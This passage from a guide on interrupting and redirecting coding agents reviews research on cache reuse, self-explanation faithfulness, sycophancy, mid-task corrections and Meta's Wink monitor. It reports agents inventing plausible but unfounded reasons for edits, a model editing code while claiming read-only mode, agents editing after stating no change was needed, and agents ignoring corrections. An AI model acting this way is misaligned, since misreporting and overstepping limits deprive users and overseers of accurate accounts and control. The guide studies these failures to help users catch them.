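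But some of the old request's work can be reused. Before a model writes its first word, it processes the whole context and stores intermediate values for each token in the KV cache. A corrected request usually begins with the same text as the old one, so the stored values for that shared text remain valid. The server has to stop the old request from having any further effect without discarding those values.

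RETIRE, a system that Zhang and colleagues built on top of vLLM, gives each attempt at a piece of work a version number and attaches that number to everything the attempt produces. When the harness replaces version $e$ with version $e+1$, the server goes through five stages.

1. Advance: it makes $e+1$ the current version and rejects all further output from $e$, including text already waiting for delivery.
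2. Fence: it stops launching work for $e$ and makes sure that nothing from $e$ can still write to the values it wants to keep.
3. Align: it finds the longest opening stretch that the two contexts share and checks that the stored values for it are complete and compatible.
4. Resume: it starts $e+1$ from those values and processes only the rest of the new context.
5. Reclaim: it frees the old version's memory while $e+1$ is already running.

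An ordinary cancellation without reuse takes

$$T_{\text{abort}} = T_{\text{tail}} + T_{\text{full}}$$

where $T_{\text{tail}}$ is the time until the old work lets go and $T_{\text{full}}$ is the time to process the new context from the beginning. With RETIRE the delay becomes

$$T_{\text{versioned}} = T_{\text{safe}} + T_{\text{align}} + T_{\text{suffix}}$$

which covers reaching a safe stopping point, checking the shared part and processing the remainder. In a test with an input of 8,192 tokens, 90% of it shared, the median wait for the first new token fell from 1,127 to 951 milliseconds. Comparing the trials in pairs gave a median reduction of 17.1%. Faster stopping alone gave 5.6%, and reuse alone 10.3%.

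A single user pressing Esc might not notice the difference, because RETIRE performed within 2% of vLLM's ordinary cache when that cache still held all the shared values and the new request arrived immediately. RETIRE helped much more when other requests had pushed those values out of memory, or when corrections came in bursts. Zhang and colleagues replayed the timing of the busiest two minutes from a month of coding-agent records, which contained 751 interruptions followed by a new task. Ordinary cancellation delivered 40,499 obsolete tokens and only three of the nine final requests made any progress, while RETIRE delivered no obsolete tokens and all nine made progress. They used standard inputs instead of the original conversations, and didn't test the servers behind Claude Code or Codex.

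RETIRE controls only the model's output and the server's memory, so the harness still has to deal with actions outside the server. For example, RETIRE can't stop a test run that the harness has already started or recall an email already sent.

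## Asking the agent why it did something

The shop's developer has pressed Esc and asks the agent why it changed `config/cache.py`. The agent answers that a nightly cleanup job was deleting reset tokens, the secret codes in password-reset links, whenever their cache entries expired, so the entries had to last longer. The explanation is plausible, but the agent never opened the cleanup job's file. `jobs/cleanup.py` appears in the log only once, in the list of files from the search at call 3.

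Someone who asks an agent "why" may want to know what evidence it acted on, how it read the request, or what caused its behaviour. The user can find the evidence in the log, and asking the agent to restate the task usually reveals how it read the request. For the cause, the user has to rely almost entirely on the agent's own explanation, which is weak evidence.

### Evidence, reading and cause

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, lists what a full record of a tool call contains: the tool, its arguments, the result and the effect of that result on later steps. An ordinary session log has all but the last of these, so it shows what the agent had seen of the shop's code by call 15, which was two search results and the contents of twelve files. The cleanup job isn't one of the twelve. The model may know from its training that web shops often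 have such jobs, but it can only guess that this shop has one.

The order of the calls also matters, because the agent may open `jobs/cleanup.py` only after the developer asks about the edit, and what it finds then can't have led to an edit at call 15. The developer can read the file to check whether the job really deletes tokens, but that is a separate question from why the agent made the edit.

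To learn how the agent read the request, she can ask it to state in one sentence what she wanted and where in the code that applies. If the answer is "keep cached data for an hour", the misreading is obvious. The check takes a few seconds, and agents misread the developer's intent in over a quarter of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found. A correct restatement doesn't prove that the edits are right, because the original request is still in the context and the model can paraphrase it even if its edits followed a different reading. This is harder to do when the model also has to name the place in the code.

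Saying that something caused an agent's action implies that the agent would have acted differently without it. To test whether the agent edited the cache because its first search turned up a timeout of 300, the developer could return to the start, change that number and run the task again, several times because the model's output varies. Hardly anyone would do that for a task as small as a password link, so people ask the model instead.

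The model produces its explanation from the text in its context, like all its other output. If the agent wrote down a reason before the edit, that reason is in the context and the model can repeat it. Otherwise the model has to come up with a reason that fits the rest of the text, such as a job that deletes tokens.

### Can a model explain its own behaviour?

Researchers call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it describes what actually determined the model's behaviour. The story about the cleanup job is plausible. It might also be faithful, if the agent guessed at the job from its file name before call 15. But the model may have produced the story only when the developer asked.

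*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures how faithful a model's explanation is by whether reading it helps an observer predict the model's answers in similar cases. An explanation that reveals how the model decides should improve those predictions.

1. A model reads a short description of, say, a heart patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer.
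2. The researchers pick another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features, such as age.
3. A predictor, which is another language model, sees the original case and answer and guesses what the model will decide about the new patient. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The model decides about the new patient, and the researchers count the correct guesses.

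The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanations remove:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the predictor's accuracy, and NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, which is an NSG of 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%, which correspond to 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy.

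Any sensible account of an answer might help a predictor, so this doesn't yet show that models know anything special about themselves. To test that, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations still helped more, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points out of a gain of 30 to 36, so another model's explanation could have supplied most of the benefit.

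Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors into the wrong guess. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it would avoid active measures when the numbers were equal. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, even though the numbers were still equal.

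In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that self-explanations come from introspection, arguing that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer. They also argue that asking for an explanation can change the decision, and that a model may give a coherent but false reason because it is flattering the user, making things up or following a bias. They also distrust tests that change the input to see whether the answer changes. Such tests assume that a model responds consistently to identical and nearly identical inputs, but models often respond inconsistently to both.

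Mayne and colleagues have a partial reply. They compared real records, not artificially altered ones, and estimated how much of the remaining error was due to random variation. For one model, Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor would have achieved a gain of 77.8%, but the explanations achieved 35.6%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall. The small advantage of a model's own explanations is also evidence against the claim that it has no access at all to its own workings. The worry that asking changes the decision matters less if the user asks after the edit.

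Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate prediction from introspection. An explanation can help someone predict a model's next answer without accurately describing how the model reached its last one. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating self-explanations as arguments for a person to evaluate, and they cite studies in which people found such explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. For the developer, the agent's explanation about cleanup is a useful hint about what it may do next, such as editing the job, but a poor guide to what happened at call 15.

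Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried to improve matters by training. They used a narrower measure. One of their examples asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. The researchers add a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. If the model's answer changes from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", the word had influence. If the new explanation cites the word, it counts as a mention. The score is the correlation between influence and mention over many questions, which for two yes-or-no quantities is

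$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}\,n_{00} - n_{10}\,n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}$$

where $n_{10}$ is the number of cases with influence but no mention, $n_{01}$ the number with a mention but no influence, and so on. Suppose the added word mattered in 50 of 100 cases, and the explanations cited it in 40 of those and in 10 of the others. Then $\phi = (1600 - 100)/2500 = 0.6$. A model that cites every added word, or none, earns no credit.

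Before training, two models with 8 billion parameters scored close to zero, meaning that whether they mentioned a word was almost unrelated to whether it had influenced their answers. The researchers then rewarded the models each time mention and influence agreed, and scores on randomly added words rose to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 and 0.404 for Qwen3. For added hints, such as a teacher's opinion about the answer, the paper reports 0.664 and 0.607. It reports the same two scores for a different training method, so one pair may be an error. Some of the improvement may also be an artefact, because the researchers determined influence only before training, and the models' answers may have changed since.

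That other method trained the models to say yes or no when asked whether a word had changed their answer. They learned to do this fairly well but still failed to mention the word when they explained their answers.

The low scores before training seem at odds with the results of Mayne and colleagues. The size of the models may be one reason, but the kind of factor probably matters more. A sensible-sounding justification will often mention age or chest pain, because a doctor might well cite them, but it will usually leave out a stray adverb. The match between "5 minutes" and a timeout of 300 seconds is more like the adverb. It may be what drew the agent to the cache, but the agent could easily leave it out of an explanation and give a reason that sounds more like engineering.

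Both experiments used single questions with short answers, and neither tested whether an agent could explain a tool call it had made 15 steps earlier. *From Features to Actions* (2026) points out that explanations of agents have to account for sequences of actions and tool calls as well as the final output, which leaves more room for error. The general doubt about explanations still applies to agents, because an agent's model writes them in the same way, but the percentages from these experiments don't show how often an agent's account of an edit is right.

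One advantage with agents is that their explanations can be checked against a log. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) evaluates written explanations of an agent's run partly by comparing them with the original trace, and a developer can do the same by hand for a single claim.

### When the agent takes a question as an order

Asking an agent about its code can prompt it to make more edits. The evidence is mostly user reports, so we don't know how often this happens. In *How to stop Gemini 3 Pro from aggressively rewriting code without permission?*, a thread on a Google forum, a user describes asking the model to explain code that was still awaiting review. The model started editing the code again, and rejecting the new edits also deleted the code under review. Several people in the thread had written rules telling the model to stay read-only, but it often broke them. One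 posted a screenshot in which, by their account, the model wrote that it was in read-only mode and edited anyway.

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, offer a possible mechanism. They studied what makes a model start its reply with a tool call instead of ordinary text. In the small model Qwen3-8B, the average probability of a tool call was 0.85 for a neutrally worded coding request, but 0.004 for a request with a verb of analysis, such as "discuss". It was also close to zero for every request when the researchers removed the part of the prompt that shows the format of a tool call. The instructions that turn a model into an agent thus seem to make calling a tool the default, which certain verbs then suppress. When the researchers disabled five internal features responsible for much of the suppression, the model called a tool on 25.5% of the same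 analysis requests.

A question without such a verb may leave the default in place. Gong and colleagues also wrote 600 requests that contained no instruction to act, including questions beginning "Is it true that". At least 160 of them still led to a tool call. They found the same suppression in seven models of up to 24 billion parameters, but they had selected coding requests in which changing the verb changed the behaviour, so the effect may be weaker in everyday use. A tool call can also be harmless, since reopening a file is often the best way to answer a question about it.

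### When the agent takes a question as criticism

The agent may also abandon a correct choice. Suppose it had gone straight to `auth/tokens.py`, and the developer, surprised to see it in the login code, had asked, "Why did you touch auth?" If the agent had apologised and reverted the edit, she would have lost the correct fix.

Researchers study this as a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) had six models judge whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine. When the user replied "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer", the models changed between 4% and 11% of their judgements. When the user instead stated the opposite view, they changed between 15% and 34%, mostly from right to wrong. Jittham reports that accuracy fell by 6.3 points on average,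 but the reported changes of judgement imply a loss about twice as large, so the figures are best treated as rough. The models are also old by now and had no tools.

Other measurements vary widely. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models reversed about 46% of their answers after being asked "are you sure?". In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), released models gave up between 6% and 52% of even their most firmly held correct answers after a bare challenge. That paper traces this behavior to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) finds that step-by-step reasoning reduces the behavior in some models but barely affects it in others, and that OpenAI's o3-mini hardly gave way.

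A challenge can also do good, because some of the answers it dislodges are wrong. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both effects in four small models on multiple-choice questions. Let $a$ be the share of answers that were right at first, $c$ the share of wrong answers that the model corrects after the challenge, and $k$ the share of right answers that it abandons. Accuracy then changes by

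$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

so the challenge helps only if $a < c/(c+k)$. With room for a reply of up to 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, which puts the threshold at 76%. It had been right 66% of the time, so it gained 5.7 points. When Lee cut replies off at 96 tokens, the gain disappeared.

*Not One Belief* (2026) reports that empty challenges made correct answers wrong and did not fix wrong ones. Lee's result suggests that room to reason might explain the difference, though that paper also used a different kind of question, with short factual answers. If the break-even rule holds for agents, a blunt challenge makes sense when the agent is probably wrong, as at call 30, and does harm when the agent is usually right about such things.

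The closest evidence on real coding agents comes from a study of repeated requests. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user asked Codex and Claude Code ten times in a row to refactor code, which means tidying its structure without changing what it does. The code was already clean, and the user never named a target or gave a reason. The agents left the code alone in only 454 of 3,000 turns.

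On short programs, Claude Opus 4.8 stopped soonest, after about three turns on average, but it also did the most editing after its first stop. On larger student projects, it edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which it said no change was necessary, though the keyword search that identified those statements may have misclassified some. The user's messages were orders, and the researchers made the user deliberately demanding, so the study can't show how an agent reacts to a single "why". It suggests that an agent may not stick to its stated judgement when prodded repeatedly.

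### How to ask

If the developer already knows that an edit is wrong, she can correct it without asking why the agent made it. Asking is useful when the agent might have seen something that she hasn't. She should normally stop the agent first, because it may answer a steering message and then carry on with the task.

A setting that blocks edits is safer than an instruction not to edit. Cursor has an Ask mode for this, and plan mode serves the same purpose in other tools. In Claude Code, the `/btw` command asks the model a side question, which it answers from the current context without using tools or changing the course of the main task. This suits questions about the evidence behind an action, since anything the agent acted on should be in the context unless compaction has removed it. In the Gemini thread, people who gave up on written rules had more success with a setting that let them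 approve or deny each edit.

If no such setting exists, the message itself can rule out action: "This is only a question. Don't edit files or run commands. Explain which file and line led you to edit `config/cache.py`." Gong and colleagues' work gives some reason to prefer verbs of analysis, but the user reports show that an agent may ignore even an explicit ban. Adding "I'm not asking you to change it" is also worthwhile, although a standing instruction to stick to its answers may not help much. In Lee's experiments with short replies, telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect.

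The developer should ask before she gives her own view. In Jittham's experiment, a stated opinion swayed the models about three times as often as a bare "Are you sure?", and *Not One Belief* likewise attributes most of the persuasion to the answer the user supplies. She should also avoid suggesting a reason, because if she asks "Did you change it because of the 300?", the agent can just say yes.

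The most useful questions have answers that she can check without trusting the agent.

| Question | What it is for | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Which file and line led you to edit this? Quote the line." | The evidence | Find the read in the log, before the edit, and compare the quotation with the file |
| "Which files have you read that create or check a reset link?" | Gaps in the evidence | Compare the answer with the files in the log; in the shop there are none |
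| "In one sentence, what did I ask for, and where in the code does it apply?" | The reading of the request | Compare it with what the user meant |
| "If this edit is right, what happens to a reset link after ten minutes?" | The diagnosis | Request a link and try it after ten minutes |

None of these reveals the cause of the agent's behaviour, but the developer rarely needs to know it. She needs to know whether the edit has any support, and the question about the file and line is enough to find out. If the agent names `jobs/cleanup.py`, she can see from the log that this is wrong, and if it names the timeout in `config/cache.py`, she can see that the line is unrelated to reset links.

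If the agent backs down instead, she can ask which line changed its mind. If it reversed itself without new evidence, she has no more reason to trust its new position than its old one.

A false explanation can also mislead the agent later. Unless she asked through a side question, the explanation about the cleanup job is now in the agent's context, and the agent may try to "fix" the job next. In her next message, she should tell the agent that the log shows no read of `jobs/cleanup.py` and that it shouldn't rely on that explanation.

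## Wording a redirection so that the agent acts on it

The shop's developer now knows that nothing supports the agent's edit to the cache, and she needs to redirect it. Suppose she writes, "No, not the cache, I meant the password links." The agent may well find `auth/tokens.py` and change the constant. But she hasn't said what to do with the files it has already edited, so the agent could fix the links and still leave the shop's pages up to an hour out of date.

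The wrong guess stays in the context alongside her message, so the model has to work out which parts of the earlier text still hold. Several studies have tested how well models do this, mostly with users who change or complete their request partway through.

### Web tasks with a change halfway through

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, a set of 165 tasks for agents that operate a web browser. The tasks take place on a forum, a code-hosting service, a map site, an online shop and the shop's management pages.

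1. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote a task so that the first request was flawed, and wrote a message to repair it. The researchers checked by hand that the message was necessary.
2. The agent worked on the flawed request alone, and the researchers counted its actions.
3. They replayed the run up to 60% of that count, inserted the message and let the agent continue with the website in the state it had reached.

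The message could be an addition (a missing detail), a revision (a correction to a wrong detail) or a retraction (the removal of an extra condition). To measure how quickly agents adapted, the researchers used a success curve:

$$SR(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\tau_i \le k]$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks and $\tau_i$ is the number of actions the agent took between the message and completing task $i$. The bracket is 1 if $\tau_i \le k$ and 0 otherwise, so $SR(10)$ is the share of tasks completed within ten actions of the message.

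After an addition, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of six models, reached about 50% within ten actions and 55% within thirty. The other models ended between roughly 23% and 44%. For all three kinds of message, the curves rose steeply for about ten actions and then flattened. If an agent hasn't changed direction after about ten actions, waiting longer will probably help little.

The table shows the results for Opus 4.5. In the second column, the agent never received the message, but the researchers still judged it against the corrected request.

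| Message | Success without it | Success with it | Tasks that succeeded only without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13.3% | 55.2% | 1 |
| Revision | 2.4% | 53.9% | 1 |
| Retraction | 30.3% | 51.5% | 6 |

These percentages come from the paper's counts of paired runs. Its appendix appears to swap two labels for revisions and retractions, but only one reading fits the curves. Agents often succeeded without the retraction, presumably because an extra condition doesn't always change the outcome. A retraction can also do harm, since Mistral Large 3 failed 10 of the 21 tasks it completed without one.

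In a separate test, the first request had several flaws and each message repaired one of them. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 5.45% of tasks with no messages, 21.21% with one, 36.36% with two and 41.82% with three. The first request deliberately left out information the agent needed, so an agent could hardly succeed without any messages. The figures show that agents can use information that arrives late, but without a comparison to agents given a complete request from the start, they aren't evidence that interrupting an agent improves its work. More messages didn't always help, since DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate fell slightly, from 21.21% with two to 20.61% with three.

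Zou and colleagues also varied the timing. Opus 4.5 did better when an addition came 40% of the way through or later (about 55% to 57%) than at 20% (47%). They report that smaller models did worse with late messages, but part of that evidence is doubtful because the figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical at three of the four positions, which looks like a copying error.

One failure from the map tasks is especially relevant to the shop. The agent had to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. After it had entered a starting point downtown and clicked "Go" on the directions page, the user changed the starting point to Randyland. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the form, so it reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it updated the form and had the site recompute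 both routes before answering.

The developer's agent could fail the same way, writing "You're right, this is about reset links" but still leaving 3600 in `config/cache.py`. An acknowledgement shows that the message reached the model, but she has to check the files to know whether the agent acted on it.

The models in InterruptBench date from 2025. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 181 web tasks. Revisions arrived when the agent reached a set stage, for example, once it had seen the search results. Some were conditional, such as a message that overnight flights were acceptable if daytime flights cost over $150 more.

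The models fully completed between 28.2% and 43.1% of these tasks. Each task had about seven requirements and the agent had to meet them all, so the revisions aren't the only reason for the low scores. A more direct measure is how often the agent's next few actions fitted the revised request, which was about two-thirds of the time, with only 2.6 points between the best model and the worst. Results improved when the researchers rewrote the instruction and left the browser as it was, but got worse when they reset the browser. This suggests that a redirection should state the current request clearly and preserve useful progress.

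### Old requirements that stay in force

A user who changes her mind replaces one requirement with another. If $G$ is the set of things she wants, replacing $g$ with $g'$ gives

$$G' = (G \setminus \{g\}) \cup \{g'\}$$

The context, however, keeps both $g$ and $g'$, along with any work that the agent based on $g$.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, measured how much this hurts a model's performance. Their test, IntentFlux, turns 125 tasks with known answers, such as writing programs or database queries and doing sums, into dialogues. A simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements, then asks for the result without summarizing them. The researchers compared performance in these dialogues with performance when the model gets the final task in a single message.

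Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, got 58% to 64% of the tasks fully right from a single message. They got 29% to 45% right in the mildest dialogues and 18% to 26% in the hardest. Even the mildest dialogues contained more changes than most people would make in one sitting, so a single correction should lower the success rate by less than this.

The length of the dialogue explains little of the loss. In one comparison, the average score was 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 for a dialogue in which the user never changed requirements, and 0.469 for a dialogue with the same number of turns in which the user did.

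Part of the problem is that a model can keep conclusions it drew from a requirement that the user has since changed. Suppose a user says the shop runs on one database and later corrects this to another. The agent may stop mentioning the first database but keep a plan that only made sense for it. Summarising the conversation didn't reliably help, because a summary can preserve the old requirement, the new one and the outdated plan.

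Keeping an explicit list of current requirements helped more. A second model updated the list, removed any requirements the user had replaced and the conclusions that depended on them, and passed the result to the agent's model. The average score rose from 0.367 to 0.467. With a perfect list it reached 0.549, still well below the single-message score, so the old dialogue appears to reduce performance somewhat even when the model has a correct list of what the user now wants. This is one reason to start again after many changes, as discussed later.

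In the part of the study where the agent used tools, its partial-credit score was 0.103 lower when the final message didn't restate the request than when the agent received the final request directly. When the final message did restate it, the gap was no longer visible. The share of fully completed tasks didn't change in either case, but a restatement takes only one sentence, so it seems worth including.

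*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports that users in its tests could derail the model by proposing a change and then rejecting it, even though the task stayed the same. A developer who thinks aloud in her message ("maybe we should store the tokens elsewhere, no, leave that") may therefore get the change she decided against. It's safer to settle such questions before writing to the agent.

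### Corrections that the model doubts

A model can also register a correction and then go back to the original version. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026; first posted October 2025) studied this in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers altered a detail in maths and programming problems, let the model reason for 10% to 90% of its usual length, then inserted the correction directly into its reasoning.

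Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. In one problem, a jury awarded scores from 0 to $y$, and the correction changed the lowest score to 1. The model went back to the original statement, which gave 0, and wavered between the two values. This behavior, which the study calls self-doubt, accounted for roughly 80% of the errors after corrections when the interruption came at the 30% mark, though the GPT-OSS models showed little of it.

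Adding a short piece of guidance after the correction removed the problem on two easier sets of maths questions and reduced it on competition maths and programming. The guidance was written in the model's own voice and stated that the model had verified that the update came from the user and that it needed to revise its reasoning. A paraphrase worked about equally well, so the exact words don't seem to matter.

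A user of a coding agent can't normally write into the model's reasoning, but in the same study, sending the correction as an ordinary user message worked almost as well as inserting it into the reasoning with guidance, and better than inserting it there without guidance. If the original request contained a mistake, a reasonable adaptation is to quote it and say that the new value replaces it, so that the model has no reason to try to reconcile the two: "I wrote 5 minutes in my first message. That was wrong, and 10 is correct."

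Adding "and be quick about it" may make the agent less accurate. In the same study, some models stopped reasoning almost at once when asked to answer faster, and accuracy on hard problems dropped by up to 30%.

These findings come mostly from small open models working on single problems without tools. The main results cover Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small, with a few larger open models in the appendix. The researchers couldn't run the full test on closed models because their interfaces don't allow inserting text into the reasoning. An agent gets new evidence from its tools, which might settle a doubt that a model without tools would keep returning to.

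### Automatic corrections at Meta

The largest body of evidence on correcting agents while they work comes from Meta, where a second model sends the corrections. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that regularly checks a coding agent's log for departures from the request, repetitive loops and repeated tool errors. If the system finds a problem, it writes a correction, which the harness adds to the agent's context without showing it to the user. The agent keeps working while the check runs.

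In one case, a user had asked the agent to run a particular review tool in its "thorough" mode, but the agent started reading the code by hand. Wink's correction named the tool and the setting, and the agent then ran it. The agent already had the instructions in its context but needed to be pointed to the one it had missed, which a message saying only "follow the instructions" would not have done.

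Nanda and colleagues had a language model judge whether agents recovered, based on the 15 steps after a correction. To count as recovered, an agent had to stop the specific misbehaviour and make clear progress.

| Problem | Recovery in conversations with one correction | Recovery in conversations with several |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from the request | 87.83% | 78.52% |
| Loops | 94.29% | 73.78% |
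| Tool errors | 91.63% | 87.92% |
| All | 90.93% | 79.07% |

The 90.93% figure overstates the recovery rate, because a conversation in which the first correction works is less likely to need a second. The rate for both groups together is 84.9%. The researchers checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand and found that about one in seven of the supposed recoveries wasn't real. They also acknowledge that some agents would have recovered without help. An agent can also count as recovered without completing the task correctly.

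Meta's live experiment is better evidence that the corrections had an effect. For 15 days, Wink ran on half of the traffic. In that half, engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session, and sessions used 5.3% fewer tokens than in the other half. These gains are modest, but they are averaged over all sessions, including the many that needed no correction.

The researchers also read a sample of logs. In 26% of the recoveries, the correction had reminded the agent of the original task and given it an updated plan. In another 17%, it had told the agent not to do more than the user had asked. These percentages are shares of the successes, so they don't show which wording works most often. The most common reason for failure, at 37%, was that the agent ignored the correction. Even a specific correction can fail, so the user still has to watch what the agent does next.

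### Editing the files directly

The developer could also change `RESET_LINK_TTL` to 3600 herself, which takes a few seconds and leaves no wording to misread. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that users changed the code themselves in 59.0% of the sessions in SWE-chat, the collection of real coding sessions described earlier.

To see how agents respond to a user's mistaken edit, researchers gave nine models 200 bug-fixing tasks. When the agent reached the relevant code, the harness applied a small edit in the user's name, with a message defending it. The edit was plausible but wrong, and no correct fix could leave it in place. The harness could apply it up to three times, with increasingly insistent messages.

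On average, success fell by 7.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 lost 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, but Qwen3-Coder lost 16.5. Some runs failed after the user's edit even though the same model had solved the task undisturbed. In 63.3% of these, the user's mistake was still active at the end. So an agent may build around a user's bad edit when it should question the edit.

The edit affected success more than the message did. In a test with four models, the message alone changed success by between −2.0 and +3.0 points, while the edit alone lowered it for every model, by 1.0 to 9.5 points. Three of the four models did worse with both the edit and the message than with the edit alone. But the message insisted that the wrong code was right, so these tests don't show that a truthful notice is useless.

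When the simulated user made a small edit towards the right fix, average success across seven models barely changed, going from 75.1% to 75.0%. The edit may have added little because the agent had already changed that part of the code.

Editing a file by hand also leaves the agent's context out of date. If the developer puts the cache timeout back to 300 herself, the context still shows the agent's successful change to 3600. She should tell the agent which file she changed and have it read the file again before continuing. She should also avoid editing a file while the agent is writing to it.

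*Cassette-Editor* (2026) describes a video editor that blocks manual changes while the agent is working. If the user edits during a pause, the agent's run can't continue. This avoids conflicting versions but prevents the user from steering the agent by editing during a run. In *DocuTeam* (2026), a group of agents watches a document and responds as the user edits it, which reduced the need to explain things in separate messages. That suits a discussion about a draft, where the agents offer ideas for the user to adopt, but a coding agent that changes the files itself has more opportunity to build on a misunderstanding.

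### What to put in the message

These failures suggest that a redirection needs five parts: what is wrong, what replaces it, which earlier work no longer counts, what still holds, and how to check the result.

The first part should name the mistake that led to the others. In the shop, that is the belief that the cache timeout controls reset links. If the developer complains only about the latest edit, which changed the email, the agent may undo that edit and keep the cache settings that started the trouble. Saying only "This is wrong" is even vaguer and may lead the agent to abandon something correct, as the experiments on bare challenges showed.

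The same message should tell the agent what to do instead. Repeating the original request wouldn't be enough, because the agent has already matched it to the wrong timeout. The developer should name the file and the constant if she knows them. If she doesn't, she can ask the agent to find the code that creates reset links and report back before it edits anything.

The agent also needs to know which earlier work to undo, or it may treat its edits as settled, like the starting point in the map form. The developer should list the files to revert and any conclusions to drop, such as the agent's explanation of the nightly cleanup job. When there is a lot to undo, returning to a saved state is often safer than asking the agent to reverse its own edits.

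Telling the agent which earlier work still holds keeps it from discarding the good along with the bad. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (2026) sorts earlier results into those to keep, patch or discard. In its tests on tool-using agents, redoing results that were still valid after a typical change made up 43% of the work of starting over. A leading model was unreliable at making this choice item by item, so the user should make it where she can.

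It can also help to tell the agent to continue the original task afterward. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tested voice agents that a user interrupted while they were reporting results. The agents went back to the unfinished report 74% of the time after a pause, but only 49% of the time after the user asked a question, even though their instructions required them to resume in both cases. A coding agent may behave differently, but "then carry on with the original task" is easy to add.

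The last part is a check whose result would differ if the agent were still wrong. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) describes a session in which a simulated user asked GPT-6.1 Sol for one failing case and its expected output before the agent began a repair. That gave both sides something definite to test. The user also has to be able to see the check. Later in the same session, the agent had gone from five failing tests to seven passing ones, but the simulated user's view of the changes was empty. The user therefore kept asking for fresh evidence, and the agent spent three more turns going over finished work.

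In the shop, the full test suite already passes, so the outdated reset-link test is the better check. It should fail as soon as the agent changes the right constant.

Putting the parts together, the developer might write:

> Password-reset links get their lifetime from `RESET_LINK_TTL` in `auth/tokens.py`, not from the cache timeout. First undo your edits to `config/cache.py`, `tests/test_cache.py` and `shop/stock.py`, but keep your edit to `emails/reset.html`. Disregard your earlier conclusions about the cache and the cleanup job. The goal is still for reset links to last one hour. Change `RESET_LINK_TTL` from 300 to 3600, then run the reset-link test before editing it. The test should fail because it checks for 300. If it fails, change the expected value to 3600 and run the full suite. If it passes, stop and tell me.

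The agent didn't need to edit the email, but she keeps the edit because its promise of an hour will be true once the links work. The final instruction covers the possibility that she is wrong about the constant. She could also limit which files the agent may touch.

None of these studies tested a message with all five parts against a shorter one. Each part addresses a failure that researchers have observed, but how much the whole message helps is unknown. *SWE-Together* (2026) replays real coding sessions and measures how much correction each agent needs, so a similar test could compare different wordings.

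Most corrections can be much shorter, like the earlier one about the mistyped 36000, because they leave less to clean up. For an added requirement, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) gives an example that begins "Additional requirement, no need to restart". It asks the agent to order its findings by "decision relevance" and then defines the term so the agent doesn't have to guess.

After sending the full message, the developer should watch the next few calls. The agent should restore the three files and open `auth/tokens.py`. If it acknowledges the message but searches for the cleanup job instead, she should stop it again before it makes another edit.

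## Why a plan before changes helps, and how much

The message redirecting the shop's agent had to be long because the agent had already edited four files. Suppose the agent had stopped after call 14 and written, "I'll raise the cache timeout in `config/cache.py` from 300 to 3600 seconds and update the cache tests." The developer could have replied, "No, I mean the lifetime of password-reset links", and there would have been nothing to undo.

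But a plan takes time to write and read on every task, and many tasks would have gone fine without one. The experiments on planning also measure different things. In some, the agent investigates more before it edits. In others, a stronger model writes the plan, or a person reads and changes it.

### What a plan changes

A plan shows how the agent has understood the request. In its lesson on coding agents, the UCSB Library advises users to check whether the plan resolves the ambiguities in their request the way they expected. Agents misread requests often enough to make this check worthwhile, and at this stage the user can correct a misreading in one sentence.

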